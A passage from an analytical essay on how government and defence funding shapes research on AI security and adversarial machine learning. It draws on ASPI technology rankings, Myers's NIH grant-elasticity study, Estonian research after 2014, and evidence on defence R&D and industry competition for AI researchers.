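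The United States accounts for 18% of articles on adversarial machine learning, compared with 12% of AI articles overall. Part of the difference comes from ETO's method, which counts a joint paper in full for each country. But the same method would tend to raise China's share too, and that share is lower in adversarial work than in AI generally, so the American specialisation is probably real.

The rankings that politicians and journalists quote most often come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives government money. ASPI takes the most-cited 10% of papers in each technology over five years and ranks countries by how many of these they produced. According to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, the US State Department funded the first ranking, which put China ahead in 37 of 44 technologies. ASPI (2023) concluded that Western democracies were losing the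 global technological competition.

Later versions have shown a growing Chinese lead. Coughter, writing for the American innovation-policy group SSTI, reported that the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies between 2003 and 2007, while China led in 57 between 2019 and 2023. In the 2026 update, China led in 69 of 74. These included natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, in which the United States had previously held a narrow lead.

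That result shows the ranking's main weakness, which is that a count of papers can show a country falling behind in a technology in which its companies lead. American companies still had the most capable language models in 2026, but they no longer publish much of what they know. OpenAI, for example, put its technical report on GPT-4 on its own website instead of submitting it to a conference.

Hung points out that citations are also a limited measure of quality, since they reflect the size of a field and the habits of the people in it. But Hung found that China, besides producing a lot of research, had the largest share of highly cited AI papers in recent years, so several sources agree on the broad trend even if they disagree about its size.

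ASPI uses its ranking to argue for more public spending on research. It blames the American decline on successive governments that spent too little, and says that China is gaining from investment decisions made years ago. It also recommends that Australia join the European Union's research programme to pool funding. ASPI's explanation is plausible, but its ranking contains no spending figures. American grants for AI held steady as a share of all grants from 2017 to 2022, while the country's share of AI papers fell. China's growth could explain that at least as well as American underspending.

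The University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) recommends the ranking to research leaders as a way to anticipate changes in federal priorities. Applicants can thus use the same ranking that officials use to justify spending to decide which subjects to propose.

The Australian Computer Society reported that Australia, Britain and the United States, with their papers combined, were "on par with China" in adversarial AI in the 2024 ranking. The combined figure has some practical meaning because the three countries already cooperate on defence technology through the AUKUS pact.

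The rankings also don't show how much American and Chinese researchers have worked together. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* found that their joint work on critical technologies peaked in 2019. The share of China's international collaborations that included American scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter by the time of the 2025 study. ASPI attributes the decline to security policies such as the China Initiative, although the pandemic began soon after the peak and also disrupted travel and laboratory work.

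Defense Department institutions cut back less sharply. Their papers with Chinese co-authors fell from 245 in 2019 to 219 in 2021, according to Probasco and Toney. Fewer than 25 papers a year had a co-author from the "Seven Sons", a group of Chinese universities with close links to the defence industry, and that number dropped steeply after 2018. Some of these papers were about cancer treatment or protecting the Earth from asteroids, but others were about drone swarms, sensor jamming and facial recognition.

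## Whether government money changes what researchers study

The number of American papers on attacks against machine learning fell while DARPA and IARPA were funding such research, so funding for a topic and the number of papers about it can move in opposite directions. Even when both rise, the funding may not be the cause.

A security topic may grow because an agency pays people to study it. It may also grow because the technology has improved, since researchers had little reason to fool neural networks until the networks worked well enough to use. Or researchers may carry on with the same work but relabel it in the funder's language. Grant totals can't separate these explanations. For example, AI's share of American grants stayed flat from 2017 to 2022, while the field changed enormously.

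A better method is to compare researchers who won a grant with researchers who proposed equally good work and lost. Suppose that papers on AI security make up 15% of both groups' output before the award, and that five years later they make up 40% of the winners' output and 30% of the losers'. The winners' share rose by 25 percentage points, but the losers' share rose by 15 without the grant, so the grant accounts for about 10 points. Technical progress or fashion probably accounts for the rest. This comparison can still understate the total effect of public money, because losing applicants often find another funder for the same project.

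Studies of funding's influence need to check separately whether researchers have only relabelled their work. If a laboratory renames its image recognition work "robust battlefield perception", its titles and abstracts will change, but its data, citations and experiments will stay the same. Comparing only titles and abstracts will make the relabelled work look like new research.

### What it costs to move a scientist

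The most useful evidence comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists can propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

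These calls resemble security solicitations in some ways. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, and NIH staff use the calls to fill gaps in what they already fund. The staff also dilute the political requests. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, for example, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call about dangerous microbes.

Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each funding call, giving extra weight to rare terms that appeared in both. The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money, but similarity of topic mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to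 a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The main result is that a change of topic of one standard deviation matters as much in a scientist's decision as a fourfold rise in expected grant money. Standard deviation is a common measure of the typical spread in a set of numbers, and expected grant money is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it.

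Myers illustrates this with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A closely related next project would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. The team would need about four times the expected funding to find the second project as attractive as the first, though an outsider might see little difference between them.

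The dollar figures come from Myers's earlier accounts of the research. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of a draft from that year, which put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change at an extra $1 million a year. In a 2019 summary, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to accept a 30% change of topic. The fourfold ratio is safer to use elsewhere, since the dollar amounts depend on grant sizes and prices at the time. The applications that Myers used to measure the grants' effects date from around 2004.

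Myers also tested whether the winners did different research. Some applicants had proposals of equal quality but different chances of winning, because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budgets. Among these applicants, the winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. This is good evidence against pure relabelling, because Myers compared papers and not just proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years, and most of the winners did not become lasting specialists in the subject.

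Targeted calls may still be worth the extra money, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued them. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found in 2023 that a larger program, the American research contracts of the Second World War, helped start clusters of invention that kept growing for decades. ARPA's support for a few AI laboratories, which began in the 1960s and continued for many years, looks more like those contracts than like a single NIH call.

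Scientists have a good reason to resist changing topics. In a 2025 Nature study, Ryan Hill and colleagues described a "pivot penalty". They measured how far a researcher had moved by how little the journals cited in a new paper overlapped with those the researcher had cited in the previous few years. Across millions of papers, larger moves were associated with less impact, and patents showed a similar pattern.

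The penalty held across fields and career stages and has grown over five decades. Researchers may change topic because their old work was going badly, which could explain the penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at sudden events that pushed or pulled researchers into new subjects, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. The pandemic is a fair comparison for a new security threat, because governments wanted help quickly from people trained in something else. An agency facing such a threat can get that help, but should expect weaker papers from newcomers than from specialists.

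### What $40 million could buy in AI

Suppose an agency spends $40 million on a five-year programme to draw researchers into AI security. The table applies Myers's costs to that budget and adds a guess for computer science.

| Assumption | Cost per researcher | Researchers who would change topic |
|---|---|---|
| A 30% change of topic, from the 2019 summary | $4 million | 10 |
| An extra $1 million a year for five years, from the 2018 draft | $5 million | 8 |
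| Computer scientists cost a quarter of the 2019 figure (a guess) | $1 million | 40 |

By Myers's figures, the programme would redirect eight to ten people, and the effect would fade after four to five years. The number may be lower, because the $4 million is what a scientist must expect to receive on average when deciding whether to apply. Applicants to the NIH's targeted calls won about 47% of the time, so ten scientists would write proposals on the new topic, but only about five would win, with grants of about $8.5 million each.

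The average NIH grant in Myers's data was worth about $1.9 million over its life, so an agency with $40 million could fund about 21 grants of that size. Most applicants would already work on closely related subjects, since they are the researchers who would find an ordinary grant worth the effort. The agency could report that it had funded 21 AI security teams, but many of them would have done similar research anyway.

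Britain's Alignment Project awards an average of at most £450,000 a project, far less than Myers's estimates suggest it would take to change researchers' direction substantially. Either AI researchers will change topics for much less money than biomedical scientists, or the fund mostly supports people who were already interested. Anyone could investigate this by comparing the winners' papers from before and after their grants.

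There are good reasons to think it takes less money to get AI researchers to change topics than biomedical researchers. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2021) studied fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment and materials published substantially less for a long time, while those who lost only general equipment recovered quickly. An AI researcher's main equipment is general. The same processors can train an image classifier one week and test it for backdoors the next, and the software and many of the models are free to download.

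Funders can also make it easier for researchers to change subject, instead of paying them to accept the difficulty. Myers found it surprising that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change subject. The public tools and test collections from GARD and TrojAI make switching easier because newcomers don't have to build everything from scratch. They also remain available after the grants end, so they may do more than the grants to keep researchers working on a topic. DARPA's AI Forge inquiry, which asks universities what AI research they can do, could help the agency find researchers who need little incentive to switch.

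But AI researchers still have to learn a new literature and earn a reputation in it, and the pivot penalty appears in nearly every field. The direction of Myers's findings should therefore apply to academic AI better than the amounts do. Funding will mostly attract researchers who already work on related topics, and larger changes of topic will take more money.

The size of each grant may matter as well. In a survey described in National Bureau of Economic Research conference slides, professors at major American universities expected to use larger grants to expand existing projects and smaller ones to start new projects. The questions were hypothetical, and a new project may not be far from the old one. Still, an agency that wants new topics might do better with many small awards than with a few large ones, if researchers can switch topics easily.

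### Estonia after 2014

Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014 alarmed Estonia, which borders Russia and had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (Gao and Ding, 2026) examines Estonian research before and after the intervention, using 17,952 project records from the country's research database for 2000 to 2019, of which 6,397 date from 2014 or later.

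They scored the language of each project as follows:

1. They collected 5,449 abstracts about war, crises and technologies that could be useful in them, and paired each with an ordinary abstract from the same field and year.
2. They worked out which words were typical of each group, giving more weight to words that few documents use.
3. They gave each project a score that rises as its wording gets closer to the first group and falls as it gets closer to the second. A score can in principle run from −1 to 1.
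4. They calculated separate scores for overtly warlike language, for dual-use technology and for eight fields, including computer science, energy and medicine.

In Estonian research, dual-use language began to rise faster after 2014, by an extra 0.0003 a year, while overtly warlike language declined slightly. Over five years, the extra rise adds up to 0.0015, about 18% of the average dual-use score. Computer science had the largest increase of the eight fields, from 0.0072 before 2014 to 0.0091 afterwards, followed by energy and engineering. Gao and Ding conclude that Estonian research turned towards technical preparedness without adopting the vocabulary of war.

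The results were somewhat different when Gao and Ding weighted projects by funding, which gives larger projects more influence. The dual-use score jumped immediately in 2014 but did not rise faster afterward than it had before. Overtly warlike language also increased, though the increase was only weakly significant. The finding that warlike language did not increase therefore holds for the typical project but is less certain for the largest ones.

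The evidence that the war caused the change is weak. The analysis has only 20 yearly averages, and the trend after 2014 depends on six of them, which do not rise steadily. Gao and Ding report that the dual-use scores from 2015 to 2019 rank in exactly the same order as the number of recorded conflict events in the previous year. This means the score fell in 2016 and again in 2017, and of the next four years only 2019 was higher than 2015.

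The match with conflict events is fragile. Gao and Ding took the events from one database up to 2017 and a far more detailed one from 2018 on, and the count jumped from 184 to 13,157. They also tested 32 such correlations, so one or two could look significant by chance.

The increase in computer science may also continue an earlier one, because its average was higher after 2014 but its trend did not measurably change. Computer science spread into most subjects in those years, including in countries that had no reason to fear Russia. Relative to its starting level, agriculture and food rose about twice as much as computer science.

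The EU's Horizon 2020 programme also began in 2014 and could explain part of the result, because the Estonian database includes projects with European money. New European calls would have changed how applicants described their work even without the war. Applying the same method to an EU country far from Russia, such as Portugal, would help to separate the two effects.

Gao and Ding say they found an association, not a causal effect. They go beyond their evidence when they attribute the change to "capability development rather than administrative relabeling", because they have only the descriptions that applicants wrote. The fall in warlike words is some evidence against crude relabelling, but an applicant can also please a funder by writing "resilience" or "secure communications". The study is a good way to spot a possible change in a country's research, but confirming it would require examining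 the projects themselves.

### Evidence from defence research

Economists have better causal evidence on defence money, though it mostly concerns companies. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France to study whether government research money replaces private research spending or encourages more of it. Governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on politics and military needs and much less on an industry's prospects.

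"The Intellectual Spoils of War?", a 2025 article, found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by about 5% to 6%. Defence money therefore seems to draw private research into an industry rather than push it out. The result covers company spending and does not show whether companies changed what they studied.

The historical estimate also can't be a guide to how much private money a new AI programme would attract, because companies spend so much more on AI than governments do. Suppose a government funds $100 million of research in an industry and companies fund $500 million. If the government adds 10%, or $10 million, the estimate implies that companies will add 5% to 6%, or $25 million to $30 million, which is believable. If companies were spending $100 billion, it would imply that the same $10 million brings in at least $5 billion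 of private money, which is not believable.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied how closely security funders specify the work, a choice every such funder faces. From 2018 the Air Force ran conventional competitions for small companies, in which officials described the technology they wanted, alongside open ones, in which companies proposed their own ideas. The researchers compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

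Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, produce patents and later sell technology to the military. Winning a conventional competition did not measurably improve any of these outcomes, though it made the company more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme. Howell and colleagues found that the benefit of openness did not come only from attracting different companies.

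This seems to conflict with Myers's more favourable view of targeted grants, but the two kinds of call differ. The NIH names a disease or a gap in knowledge and lets scientists choose their methods, whereas the Air Force's conventional topics often described a product. Both studies together suggest that agencies get better results when they specify a problem rather than a solution. That should apply to academic AI too, because professors probably know more than officials about which methods are promising, though patents and venture capital may not be the right measures of academic research.

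Whitehair and Johnson tried to trace what became of defence-funded research at universities and elsewhere. They collected papers from 2010 to 2015 that acknowledged one of four defence funders, then looked for patents that cited them. They counted a patent's owner as part of the defence industry if it held a prime contract with the Defense Department in those years.

| Funder | Patent citations | Of these, from defence contractors | Share |
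|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 6,847 | 1,851 | 27% |
| Office of Naval Research | 4,731 | 1,217 | 26% |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 4,463 | 1,130 | 25% |
| Army Research Office | 3,376 | 929 | 28% |

Papers funded by DARPA also received the most patent citations per paper, perhaps because it funds more applied work. IBM, Intel and Google were among the most prominent owners of the citing patents. Defence-funded research therefore reaches civilian companies, which supports the argument that much of it is of general use.

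Whitehair and Johnson take the steady share of about a quarter as a sign that research throughout the system is relevant to defence, but the figure cannot show that without a comparison. If defence contractors also own a quarter of the patents that cite papers funded by the National Science Foundation, then military money did not make the research more useful to the defence industry. The definition of a contractor is also broad enough to include a large technology company that sells the department ordinary computers.

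Patents are a particularly poor measure of AI security research because researchers usually publish attacks, datasets and testing tools for anyone to use, and have little reason to patent them.

Whitehair and Johnson recommend that research offices use patent figures when they review their funding, though they do not claim to have measured causal effects. They also recommend rewarding institutions whose papers often lead to patents, where that fits a programme's mission. Such a rule could change what professors study by favouring work that companies can own over work that shows their products are unsafe.

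### Competition from industry

"Crowding out" usually means that public money replaces private money, which Moretti and colleagues did not find. In AI the more serious risk is that companies can outbid a government for the people it wants to fund, and a grant can't redirect a researcher who has left the university. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson estimated in Science in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

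Higher salaries also reduce how much research a grant buys. Training an AI researcher takes years, so in the short run some of the extra money raises the pay of existing researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that studies ignoring this effect could overstate the results of government research spending by 30% to 50%. The effect is probably larger in a field where companies are competing hard for the same people.

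Computing is the other constraint. Renting eight advanced processors all year at an illustrative $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000, or about a third of the $400,000 that an average NIH grant in Myers's data paid in its first year. Eight processors are far too few to train a leading model. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

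Professors can respond by choosing subjects that need less computing, such as theory, small models or tests of models that companies have already built. Security agencies want research on some of these subjects. Testing a finished model for weaknesses costs much less than training it, and a researcher can do it with a public model and no grant. Part of the growth in papers on attacks and interpretability may therefore come from the cost of competing with companies, and agencies that fund these subjects could easily take credit for that growth.

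Industry's pull on researchers makes a government programme harder to judge. Some of the people it trains will leave for companies and stop publishing, so the programme looks less effective than it was, especially if they then protect those companies' models. Others would have studied the same subject without the grant because it was affordable, so the programme looks more effective than it was. Counting papers cannot correct for either problem. A proper study would follow both successful and rejected applicants, including those who move to industry.

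Award records usually name only the winners, but the agencies also know who lost and how reviewers rated the proposals. Howell and colleagues could make their comparison because they had this data from the Air Force. DARPA and IARPA could give researchers similar data on their AI programmes, under confidentiality rules if necessary, at very little cost compared with the programmes themselves.
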